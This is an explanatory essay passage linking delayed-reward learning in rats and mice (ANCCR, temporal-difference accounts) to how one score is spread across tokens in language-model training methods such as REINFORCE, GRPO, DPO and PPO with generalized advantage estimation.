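Sixteen minutes is 30 times the longest delay with which Dickinson's rats had learned without extra time in the chamber. Those rats learned with a 64-second delay only after they had spent time there without the lever, which would also have made food rarer in that place, so the two results fit together well. In the newer experiment, however, presses during the wait neither counted nor restarted the delay, so a rat could press again shortly before the food came. The actual delay between press and food may therefore sometimes have been much shorter than 2 or 16 minutes. In some pairs, one experience was also not enough.

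#### Where the ratio fails

Austen and Sanderson (2019), in *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning*, found evidence against explaining learning by the rate of food alone. A longer cue that ends in food normally has both a longer delay and a lower rate of food, so comparing it with a shorter cue can't show which matters. In an earlier study with mice, the researchers had matched the rates by following a 10-second cue with food on only a quarter of trials. The mice responded to it about as much as to a 40-second cue that always ended in food, which suggested that rate matters and delay does not.

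But the short cue also had a lower probability of food on each trial. In the new study, Austen and Sanderson delivered food partway through the cue and let the cue continue. They could then compare cues of equal length with food at different times, and cues of different lengths with food at the same time. When food came during the cue in every case, the delay from the start of the cue to the food affected how much the mice responded, but the rate of food didn't. Another experiment ruled out the possibility that the mice had failed to learn about the part of the cue after the food. These experiments measured how much the mice responded, and the ratio might still predict how soon they start responding.

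Taste aversion is another problem for the ratio explanation. A new light and a new taste that both occur a few hours before an illness have the same ratio, yet rats associate only the taste with the illness. The ratio can explain why rats can learn despite a delay of hours, but not which events they treat as possible causes.

### Do longer gaps between rewards help?

If the wait between rewards affects learning as much as Gallistel claims, spacing rewards differently should change how fast animals learn even when the delay stays fixed. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in thirsty mice in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. A quarter-second tone came before a drop of sugar water, with the same delay of a little over a second for every group. Mice that heard the tone about once a minute took 94 pairings on average to start licking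 in response to it, while mice that heard it about every ten minutes took 8.8.

The total training time was therefore about the same, even though one group had ten times as many pairings. The researchers found the same tenfold difference between groups with pauses of 30 and 300 seconds. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens showed the same pattern. With one-minute gaps, it began to rise at the tone an average of 59 pairings before the mice started licking, compared with 5 pairings before for ten-minute gaps. With an hour between rewards, mice took 3.6 pairings to learn, more than the 1.3 expected if the number of pairings fell in strict proportion to the length of the gap.

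The experiment varied the time between rewards but kept the gap between tone and water fixed, and the mice didn't have to do anything to get the water. It therefore tested cue–reward learning, not the effect of delaying the reward for a response. Still, a trace that lasts a fixed time can't by itself explain the result. Such a trace should be just as strong after a one-second gap whether the next reward comes in one minute or ten, yet each pairing of tone and water taught the mice ten times as much when rewards were ten minutes apart.

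Burke and colleagues checked several other explanations. Mice with widely spaced rewards also got fewer per day, so the researchers gave another group six rewards a day, one minute apart. These mice learned as slowly per pairing as the original one-minute group, even when they stayed in the chamber for another 55 minutes after their last reward. The result with the longer stay is also hard to reconcile with Gallistel's ratio. If the overall rate were just rewards divided by time in the chamber, these mice should have learned about as fast over several days as the ones with ten-minute gaps.

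The sharpest disagreement with Gallistel comes from a group for which only half the tones led to water. The tones were still a minute apart, but the rewards were now two minutes apart on average. On Gallistel's account, this halves the rate of reward during the tone and halves the overall rate, so the ratio is unchanged, and mice should need as many rewards as before, about 94. They needed 45. (Two of the ten mice never started licking at the tone, and the average leaves them out.)

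Burke and colleagues explain their results with a model called ANCCR, short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. In this model, an animal looks back from each reward, estimates how often the cue came before it, and converts that into an estimate of how often the cue leads to reward. This estimate changes only when a reward arrives, so when rewards are rare, each one has to change it more for the estimate to cover the same stretch of past experience. Vijay Namboodiri, one of the researchers, said in *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* (Dolan, 2026) that the model had predicted the proportional rule and that the team had expected its first experiments to prove the prediction wrong.

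#### The reply from temporal-difference learning

The competing theory to ANCCR is temporal-difference learning, in which the animal keeps a running prediction of future reward and learns whenever that prediction changes unexpectedly. A cue that raises the prediction produces a positive error, and many neuroscientists think bursts of dopamine carry that error. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended this theory against ANCCR in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Their paper appeared the year before Burke's experiment, so their results don't address Burke's data on spacing.

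In one experiment, mice learned that an odour, A, led to water on 75% of trials. The researchers then added extra water on trials without A. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others a third odour preceded it. In both cases, the probability of water on trials without A rose from 0 to 50%, so ΔP for odour A fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Yet only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less in response to A. Their dopamine responses to A also fell much more than those of the other mice.

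Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference by what a mouse expects just before odour A. If water often comes without warning, the mouse already expects some, and A raises the expectation only a little. If another odour always comes before the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing has less reason to expect water right away, so A still raises the expectation a lot. This explanation works only if the model keeps track of expectations between trials. ANCCR predicted similar responses in the two groups because it compares average rates of events, which were similar. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings and found none that matched the mice's responses.

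Burke and colleagues found the reverse problem when they fitted models to their spacing data. ANCCR reproduced the tenfold differences, but temporal-difference learning didn't. A modeller can add the rule to temporal-difference learning by making each update larger when rewards are rarer, but the theory doesn't require it, and the adjusted model still fitted less well than ANCCR. However, Burke and colleagues used a version of temporal-difference learning called microstimuli, which Qian and colleagues had already rejected because it didn't match their results. Qian's preferred version, in which the mouse gradually becomes surer that the next trial is about to start, hasn't yet been tested on Burke's data.

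### Does time itself matter?

If learning depends on a memory trace that decays, whether in one second or ten minutes, then time itself weakens learning. The same is true in a temporal-difference model with fixed settings, which shrinks a reward by a set amount for every moment of waiting. Gallistel argues that a delay does harm only because it makes the reward weaker evidence about what caused it. The explanation based on competing behaviour is closer to his view, since a minute in which the animal does little else should do less damage than a busy one.

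People's judgments suggest that evidence matters at least sometimes. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites experiments in which people recognised delayed causes better when they had cues to the trials' structure. The cues gave people a better idea of which earlier events to consider, without shortening the delay.

The clearest test would be to stretch every interval by the same factor. Suppose a rat gets a pellet 10 seconds after a press and usually waits 100 seconds between presses. Stretching both intervals sixfold would make them 60 and 600 seconds. If learning depends on a trace that decays at a fixed rate, the rat should need more pellets to learn, because the trace would decay further before each pellet arrived. It should need the same number if learning depends on Gallistel's ratio of the time between presses to the delay, which would still be 10.

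Yamaguchi's mice would be good subjects for such a test. They failed to learn when water came two seconds after the tone started, but their tones were only 15 to 21 seconds apart. If they still failed with several minutes between tones, the limit would more likely lie in the synapse. If they learned, the two-second delay would have been too long only because the rewards came so close together.

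## How does one score for a whole response change the probability of each token?

A pellet that drops ten seconds after a lever press can strengthen the press only if the rat has some record of what it did. A language model's training program stores the whole response, but it still has to use one score to change the probability of each token in a response of, say, 500 tokens. It does this with a formula called the policy gradient.

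### From one score to 500 tokens

A language model's probabilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The aim is to adjust them so that the model's average reward goes up. For a single prompt, that average is

J = Σ P(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over every response y that the model could give, P(y) is the probability of that response, and R(y) is its reward. A gradient, written ∇, describes how fast a quantity rises or falls as each weight changes. Changing the weights changes how likely each response is but not what reward it would get, so

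∇J = Σ R(y) ∇P(y).

No computer could add up this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P / P, so we can replace ∇P(y) with P(y) ∇log P(y):

∇J = Σ P(y) R(y) ∇log P(y).

This is now an average over the responses the model produces, so a program can estimate it from a sample. The program draws a few responses, multiplies each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. This method is called REINFORCE. Lambert notes that the name is an acronym ending in "characteristic eligibility", a term for ∇log P, which links the reward to the weights that produced the action. ∇log P serves the same purpose as an eligibility trace, but it doesn't fade because the program calculates it from the stored text.

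The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log P(y) = log π(y₁) + log π(y₂) + … + log π(y₅₀₀)

Here π(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. The gradient of the whole response is therefore the sum of 500 gradients, one per token, and the same R multiplies all of them. The formula has no term for how far a token is from the end.

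If every reward is positive, the program raises the probability of every response it samples, and better responses gain on worse ones only because their probabilities rise more. To make the method practical, developers subtract a baseline, b, from the reward, R. The baseline is usually some average of recent rewards, and the difference, R − b, is called the advantage. A response becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

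Subtracting the same baseline b from every reward changes the amount of noise in the updates but not their average. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, which makes b's average contribution zero.

### A response of two tokens

Suppose a model writes only two tokens. The first is a or b, the second is c or d, and each has a probability of 0.5. The reward is 1 if a appears and 0 otherwise, so the second token does not affect it. The baseline is 0.5, the average reward.

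The model doesn't store probabilities directly. It computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the model writes a token that had probability p, the update changes that token's logit by A × (1 − p), where A is the advantage. It changes the logit of a token that the model could have written but didn't by −A × p. (Both are then multiplied by the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each training step.)

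| Response | Reward | Advantage | Change in a's logit | Change in c's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| a d | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| b c | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| b d | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Every response raises a's logit by 0.25, even when the model writes b, because the update that lowers b's logit also raises a's. The logit of c rises or falls by 0.25, each half the time. So c gets as much credit as a when the model writes "a c", but its credit averages zero over many responses.

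The average change for c won't be exactly zero in a finite sample. If the program draws 100 responses before it changes the model, that average will typically differ from zero by about 0.25/√100, or 0.025, which is a tenth of the change for a. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of a would rise from 50% to about 62%, while the probability of c would typically move up or down by about one percentage point.

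If we swap the positions, so that the irrelevant token comes first and the one that decides the reward comes last, all the numbers stay the same.

Without the baseline, the average change in a's logit would still be 0.25, but the noise in c's average after 100 responses would be 0.035 instead of 0.025.

Noise is a bigger problem in longer responses. If a response contains 500 two-way choices and only one affects the reward, each of the other 499 has its own noise of 0.025 after 100 responses. These errors are independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.56, which is more than twice the useful change of 0.25. The program would need about 500 responses before the useful change was as large as the combined noise. One score for the whole response therefore assigns credit correctly on average, but training needs more responses when each one is longer.

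In a real model, the same weights produce every token, so an accidental change to the probability of one phrase can affect others. But a useful step can recur in many problems, and the model can learn it from all of them.

Because of the factor (1 − p), a shared advantage also affects some tokens more than others. With an advantage of 1, the gradient on a token's logit is only 0.01 if the token had a 99% probability, but 0.95 if it had a 5% probability. Much of a 500-token answer consists of tokens that were nearly certain, such as the second half of a long word. A single good score hardly changes these tokens and has the most effect where the model could easily have written something else.

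### One action or 500?

The derivation started with the whole response and split it into tokens only at the end. Chaudhari and colleagues instead treat each token as an action from the start.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that this is needless when only finished responses get a reward. They treated the entire response as a single action, which makes the task a bandit problem. (The name comes from slot machines, where you pull an arm once and get one payout.)

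With a single reward at the end, the two views lead to the same update. If the response is one action, the update is

(R − b) ∇log P(y).

If each token is an action, the program multiplies each token's gradient by the rewards that come after it, less the baseline. All the rewards before the last are zero, so the rewards that follow token 1 add up to R, and so do those that follow token 180. The update is

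(R − b) ∇log π(y₁) + (R − b) ∇log π(y₂) + … + (R − b) ∇log π(y₅₀₀)

which is the first expression written out. It makes no difference to the model whether its developers think of it as having made one choice or 500.

The equality holds only if all tokens have the same baseline, the program does not discount rewards for distance, and no token has a reward of its own. The first condition rules out a value function that makes a new prediction of the reward at each token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) identifies the last condition as the main difference between the two views, since treating tokens as actions matters most when the reward is defined for each token.

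Ahmadian and colleagues also compared the two approaches by training Pythia and Llama, two open models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the results against reference responses. In summarising posts, REINFORCE with the whole response as one action won 70.7% of comparisons, and a version that treated each token as an action won 70.4%. On general assistant conversations, the figures were 37.9% and 36.4% with Pythia, and 55.3% and 52.3% with Llama.

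These small differences are about what one would expect from the algebra, but they don't test it directly, because the two methods differed in more than the definition of an action. The token-by-token version also had a learned baseline for each position, while the other used a moving average of past rewards. The models are also old, and their responses were short, often under 100 tokens.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) takes the argument further by pointing out that adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the model's choice of token is the only source of uncertainty at each step. Because there is also only a single reward, given at the end, the paper concludes that the sequence of decisions amounts to one choice among complete responses, and that training resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers.

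That describes the update fairly, but it doesn't mean that treating tokens as actions is a mistake. A bandit algorithm ordinarily has to try each arm to learn about it. A language model never writes most of its possible responses, and it can improve only because learning from one response changes the probabilities of tokens in others.

### Feedback before the end

In the RLHF that made chatbots popular, the tokens before the last one also had their own rewards. *InstructGPT*, a 2022 model from OpenAI, is the usual reference point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit, in which the model receives a customer's prompt and responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. But training also subtracted a penalty at every token for drifting from the starting model, which had already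 learned from human demonstrations.

The penalty compares the probability that the current model gives a token with the probability that the starting model gives it. For every token except the last, the reward is

rₜ = −β log(π(yₜ) / π_start(yₜ))

and the last token gets the reward model's score as well. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT. Anthropic used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but since the two companies' reward models needn't use the same scale, the second penalty was not necessarily twenty times weaker.

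Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 in the starting model and now has 0.9. When the model writes it, the reward for that token is −0.02 × log 1.8, or about −0.012. If the model writes the alternative, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the reward is positive, about +0.032. The model writes the first token nine times as often, so the average reward is about −0.007. The average of the log ratio, here 0.37, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, which is zero only if the two sets are the same.

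A loss of 0.007 per token would add up to about 3.7 points over 500 such tokens, which is a lot when a one-point lead already corresponds to a 73% preference. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because models trained to maximize the reward without it start to produce less coherent text.

A classic RLHF model, then, did receive a signal before the end of its response. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a sparse reward from the reward model on the last token and a dense one from the penalty on each token. But the dense reward doesn't measure whether a step was any good. At token 180 of the counting problem, it would penalise the model for becoming more likely to add back the multiples of 10, and also for becoming more likely not to.

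Developers have put the penalty in different places, and this changes which tokens it affects:

- InstructGPT's training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), subtracts the penalty from each token's reward. A token then takes some of the blame for drift in the tokens that follow it, but none for drift in earlier ones.
- REINFORCE as Ahmadian and colleagues used it adds up the penalties over the whole response and subtracts the total from the score. Every token shares the blame for all the drift.
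- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer method, leaves the reward alone and adds the penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty then pulls the model's probabilities at each token directly back towards the starting model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, also calculates the penalty differently. It uses ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the starting model's probability divided by the current model's. This penalty is never negative. In the example above, it is 0.14 for the token that became more likely and 2.39 for the one that became less likely. The average, weighted by how often the model writes each token, is again 0.37, so both formulas measure the same drift.

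Some developers also adjusted β during training. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), the program raised β when the model had drifted further than a chosen target and lowered it when the model had drifted less. Each update changed β by at most 4%. Lambert reports that most newer programs keep β fixed.

InstructGPT also received feedback on individual tokens from ordinary text prediction. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so OpenAI added this training, with eight times as many passages of pretraining text as scored responses. Each passage supplied a correct next token at every position. Like the drift penalty, this training protected the model's existing abilities but did not show which part of a scored response had earned the score.

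### How GRPO compares answers

A single response doesn't show whether its prompt was easy. A correct answer to an easy prompt deserves little credit, so the baseline should be higher for easy prompts. PPO estimates the baseline with a value function, a second large model that has to learn to predict the reward. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) explain in *GRPO-λ* that this is difficult for reasoning problems because the value function has to be accurate at every token but gets only a right-or-wrong signal at the end of each response. It also starts out further behind than the policy, which is already quite good at the task.

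GRPO has no value function. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the program compares the answers with one another. The advantage of each answer is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the answer gets that number.

Suppose the model answers the counting problem from earlier eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73. Each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

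In a correct answer, the friendly summary and the step at token 180 both get +1.73. In a wrong answer, the sentences that correctly count 50 multiples of 2 get −0.58, the same as the mistake. Credit is assigned better across the whole group of answers than within any one of them, where this method looks very poor.

Suppose all eight answers are identical up to token 180, where two add back the multiples of 10 and six don't. Each shared token gets two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58. If the program weights tokens in all the answers equally, these pushes cancel and the shared opening doesn't change. The pushes first have a net effect at token 180, where those on the correct and incorrect continuations both make the correct one more likely.

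This cancellation stops once the answers diverge. The two correct answers may end with different summaries, and the program makes both summaries more likely because both answers scored 1. This is the same noise as in the two-token example, and it should average out over many groups. In practice, eight answers rarely share 180 tokens word for word, so the cancellation is only rough even before the decisive step. But the comparison still helps separate what right and wrong answers have in common from what distinguishes them.

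The size of the advantages depends on how many answers in the group are right. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) works through this case, where the rewards are 1 or 0. If q is the fraction of correct answers, a correct one gets √((1 − q)/q) and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1 − q)):

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
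| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no wrong answers |

A rare success changes the model a lot, and so does a rare failure. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, they don't change the model, because each answer's reward matters only relative to the others' rewards.

Researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits this step because the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without it, the two correct answers in the example would get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. But a question with one correct answer in eight also loses influence, and that answer may be the most useful one for the model to learn from. The absolute values of the advantages in such a group add up to 66% of the total for a group with four correct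 answers under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO.

Dr. GRPO is nearly the same as REINFORCE leave-one-out, the method Ahmadian and colleagues had recommended. REINFORCE leave-one-out compares each answer with the average of the other answers to the same prompt. In this example that gives +0.86 and −0.29, which are the Dr. GRPO numbers multiplied by 8/7. With four responses per prompt, it won 77.9% of comparisons on the summarising task, against 67.6% for PPO. So the gain from comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't depend on GRPO's exact formula.

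InstructGPT's training also produced an average of about eight responses per prompt (256,000 responses to 31,000 prompts). But PPO compared each response's score with the value function's prediction rather than with the scores of the other responses to the same prompt.

#### When the program stops pushing a token

Generating long responses takes a lot of computation, so developers often take several training steps with the same batch. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the responses, so PPO and GRPO track how much each token's probability has changed since generation. If the advantage is positive, they stop raising the token's probability once it is more than, say, 20% likelier than it was. If the advantage is negative, they stop lowering it once the token is 20% less likely.

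This limit, called clipping, is one reason tokens with the same advantage get different updates. The upper limit never affects a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20% increase would take it above 1, but a token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the limit at 0.06. Lambert points out that clipping may therefore restrict how much the probability of rare but important tokens can rise, such as those in a key reasoning step that the model seldom writes.

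Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of their training signal and that removing it did no harm. Developers of larger models have since found more reason to change it. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one average ratio for the whole response, because its developers reasoned that a score for the whole response should be paired with a limit for the whole response. CISPO limits how much the ratio can amplify a token's update but never reduces the update to zero. Neither method changes the advantage, which is still the same for every token in a response.

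### Learning from stored pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same human comparisons between pairs of responses that a reward model learns from. But it never trains a reward model, and the language model doesn't have to write anything during training. It learns directly from the stored pairs by minimising

loss = −log σ(m)

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the Bradley–Terry formula again, and m is a margin:

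m = β × [log(P(preferred) / P_start(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P_start(rejected))].

The margin starts at zero, when the model hasn't changed, and grows as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The gradient gives an update much like the earlier ones. The program multiplies the gradient of every token in the preferred response by +w, and of every token in the rejected response by −w, where w = β/(1 + eᵐ). If β is 0.1, w starts at 0.05. If training then makes each of the 500 tokens in the preferred response about 4% likelier and leaves the rejected response unchanged, the margin m rises to about 2 and w drops to about 0.012. The updates from a pair therefore shrink as its margin grows.

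As with GRPO, any opening that the two responses share cancels out, because its tokens are weighted +w in one response and −w in the other. After the shared opening, DPO gives a decisive step the same weight as a full stop. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so training can succeed even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

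DPO has no reward in the sense of a consequence that follows what the model does. Another model may have written both responses a year earlier. The human choice determines which response gets the plus sign, and w depends only on how far training has already separated the pair. Lambert therefore doesn't class DPO as reinforcement learning, although it has the same goal as RLHF with a drift penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) links DPO to the bandit view, since treating a response as one action makes such simpler methods possible.

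In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, DPO won 66.6% of comparisons in summarising, less than REINFORCE with a simple baseline. On the assistant conversations with Llama, DPO won 61.9%, more than that version of REINFORCE (55.3%) but less than the leave-one-out version with four responses (64.1%).

### Which methods do developers use now?

Most of the published evidence since 2025 concerns GRPO and its variants. Lambert lists DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models trained with GRPO, and Zhang describes R1's rewards as simply marking answers correct or incorrect. Zhang calls the shared advantage "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

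Researchers have kept that approximation but changed much of the rest of the method. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains on mathematics with a variant called DAPO, using correctness as the only reward. It leaves out the drift penalty to encourage the model to explore, and discards every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) also presents GRPO without the penalty. According to Lambert, omitting the penalty has become common as developers moved from human preferences to rewards that a program can check. This makes sense because a program that compares a number with 40 is harder to exploit than a reward model. Without the penalty, many newer reasoning models receive all their feedback at the end, unlike InstructGPT.

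Another change concerns how the program averages over tokens. The original GRPO first averages within each response, so a token in a short response counts for more than one in a long response. *PrAg-PO* (2026) instead averages over all the tokens in a group, and reports that most software libraries for this kind of training now do the same. (The choice can influence how long a model's answers become.)

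*Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trains an agent to look up evidence in a database of facts, still uses the drift penalty, with a coefficient of 0.03. Each of the agent's turns has its own advantage, which combines a reward for the evidence found in that turn with the reward for the final outcome. All the tokens the model writes in a turn share that advantage. The training update leaves out the text that the database returns, because the model didn't write it.

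These sources are research papers and reports on openly available models, so they don't establish how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their latest systems. The evidence on DPO is even weaker. Lambert and Parthasarathi et al. both include it among current methods, but that doesn't show how many developers still rely on it.

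## Do tokens far from the end of a response receive less credit?

REINFORCE and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so a token's distance from the end makes no difference. PPO gives each token its own advantage, and its λ (lambda) setting controls how quickly the direct effect of the final reward fades with distance from the end. But a token far from the end can still get plenty of credit if the value function predicts the reward well.

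### How PPO calculates a token's advantage

At every point in a response, PPO's value function predicts the reward that the finished response will get. Suppose the model solves the counting problem a quarter of the time. An accurate value function starts at 0.25 and stays there until token 180, where the model adds back the multiples of 10. The prediction then jumps to 0.9, not 1, because the model could still make an arithmetic error. The final answer is right, so the reward is 1.

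The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much better or worse things look after a token than before it:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(after) − V(before)

rₜ is the reward for token t, and the two V's are the predictions before and after that token. Nothing is left to predict after the last token, so V(after) is zero. The discount factor, γ, is usually 1 for language models.

At token 180, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. At token 500 it is 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and everywhere else it is zero. So the decisive step gets most of the credit, and that credit comes from a rise in the prediction, not from the reward, much as a conditioned reinforcer can strengthen a lever press before the food comes.

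PPO usually combines these errors by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). A token's advantage is its own TD error plus the later ones, each shrunk according to how many tokens later it occurs:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

If λ is 0, only the token's own error counts. If λ and γ are both 1, all the later errors also count in full, and the predictions in between cancel. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the advantage is then the final reward minus the prediction before the token.

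*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five tokens. The predicted rewards before each token are 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, so the first four TD errors are 0.05 each and the last is 0.1. With λ at 0.95, the last token has an advantage of 0.1 and the fourth has 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. The same calculation gives 0.188 for the third, 0.228 for the second and 0.267 for the first. The first token gets the most credit, although λ is below 1, because every token after it also raised the prediction.

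### What fades, and what doesn't

When γ is 1, the TD error at the final reward is weighted by λⁿ for a token n steps earlier. If λ is 0.95, this weight halves about every 14 tokens and is about 0.006 after 100 tokens. For token 180 in the example, which is 320 tokens before the end, the weight is less than one ten-millionth.

This fading depends on the number of tokens, not on time. When the model uses tools, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* counts only the tokens the model writes, so the text a tool returns adds no decay.

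How much the fading matters depends on the value function. The table compares the accurate value function with a poor one that predicts 0.25 at every token, so its only non-zero TD error is 0.75, at the last token.

| Token | Accurate, λ = 1 | Accurate, λ = 0.95 | Constant, λ = 1 | Constant, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (before the decisive step) | 0.75 | 0.004 | 0.75 | almost 0 |
| 180 (the decisive step) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | almost 0 |
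| 400 (friendly summary) | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.75 | 0.004 |
| 500 (full stop) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With an accurate value function and a λ of 0.95, PPO identifies the decisive step better than any score shared by all tokens could. With the constant value function and the same λ, nearly all the credit goes to the last few dozen tokens, which had no effect on the answer. Setting λ to 1 stops the credit from concentrating there, but every token in the response then receives the same advantage.

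Even with an accurate value function, a λ of 1 adds noise. Token 80 gets 0.75 in the quarter of responses where the answer is right and −0.25 in the rest, and these average to zero only over many responses. A lower λ removes most of that noise but makes the update depend more on the value function's predictions. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) describes the usual trade-off with a learned value function, in which a low λ gives low variance and high bias, and a high λ gives high variance and low bias.

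If the predictions were exact, λ would not affect the average update. An exact prediction equals the average outcome, so overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the later TD errors average zero whatever their weight. *TPPO* (2026) makes the related point that, even when λ is 1, a token's advantage equals its own change in value on average.

Lowering γ also makes the reward fade with distance, but it changes the training objective. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.08 at the start of a 250-token answer and 0.007 at the start of a 500-token one. Even with exact predictions, the model would then do better by giving shorter answers. Lowering λ changes how the program estimates credit but leaves the objective the same.

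### Why PPO failed on long answers

Developers took the common λ of 0.95 from older work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way and their total varies a lot, so reducing noise is valuable. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this setting failed when they trained a model to reason at length. Early in training, the model's responses became much shorter and its scores on math problems dropped.

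Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse first to how the value function was initialised. Developers often start it as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones a low score. The value function's predictions therefore rise as a response gets more complete, regardless of its content. These rises add up in the advantages of earlier tokens, as in the five-token example, but here they are an artefact of the initialisation. The earliest tokens got the most inflated advantages, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to this. So PPO at first gave too much credit to tokens far from the end.

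The other problem was that λ also affected how the value function learned. When λ is below 1, each prediction is trained to match a target built partly from later predictions. The final reward contributes directly to that target with a weight of λⁿ, so the value function was learning almost entirely from its own predictions at tokens far from the end. Those predictions could eventually pass back information about the reward, but they would also pass back any errors.

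Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. It trains the value function on responses from a fixed model before the policy starts to learn. It also uses separate λs for the value function and the policy. The value function always learns with a λ of 1, so its target is the actual final reward, while the policy can use a lower λ.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They first fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples of the reasoning format, then trained it on past AIME problems and some artificial ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no drift penalty. The scores below are the percentage of AIME problems solved in one attempt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

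| Method | λ for the policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | none | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

With twice the token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher, 49.4 to 48.8. The smaller effect on GPQA is not surprising, since most of the training problems were mathematical.

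The results for different values of λ are good evidence that a model can learn even when the final reward fades with distance. At a λ of 0.99, the final reward has practically no direct weight 4,000 tokens back, yet this setting scored 12.5 points higher than a λ of 1. The likely reason is that early tokens got useful credit from changes in the predictions. The scores don't prove this, because the same weights produce every token, so the model may have learned mainly from the later parts of its responses.

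The evidence for using two lambdas is weaker than it looks. In the experiment meant to test this, the model scored 29.4 without separate lambdas and 41.9 with them. But the AIME and GPQA results without separate lambdas are identical to those from the run where the policy's lambda was 1, which suggests that both lambdas were 1. If so, the experiment shows how much the score drops when the reward doesn't fade in the policy update, but not what happens when it fades in the value function's targets.

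### Setting both gamma and lambda to 1

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about λ. They trained versions of the same Qwen2.5 models using ordinary PPO with γ and λ both set to 1. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each round, the model wrote 64 responses to each of 128 problems.

Training was faster and more stable with a λ of 1 than with 0.95, and the average reward levelled off at about 0.8. With 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. The published comparison shows only training curves, without benchmark scores for the two settings. A λ of 1 also did better in a further test with a Llama model and different drift penalties. Setting γ below 1 made responses shorter and limited final performance, as one would expect if it rewards the model for finishing early.

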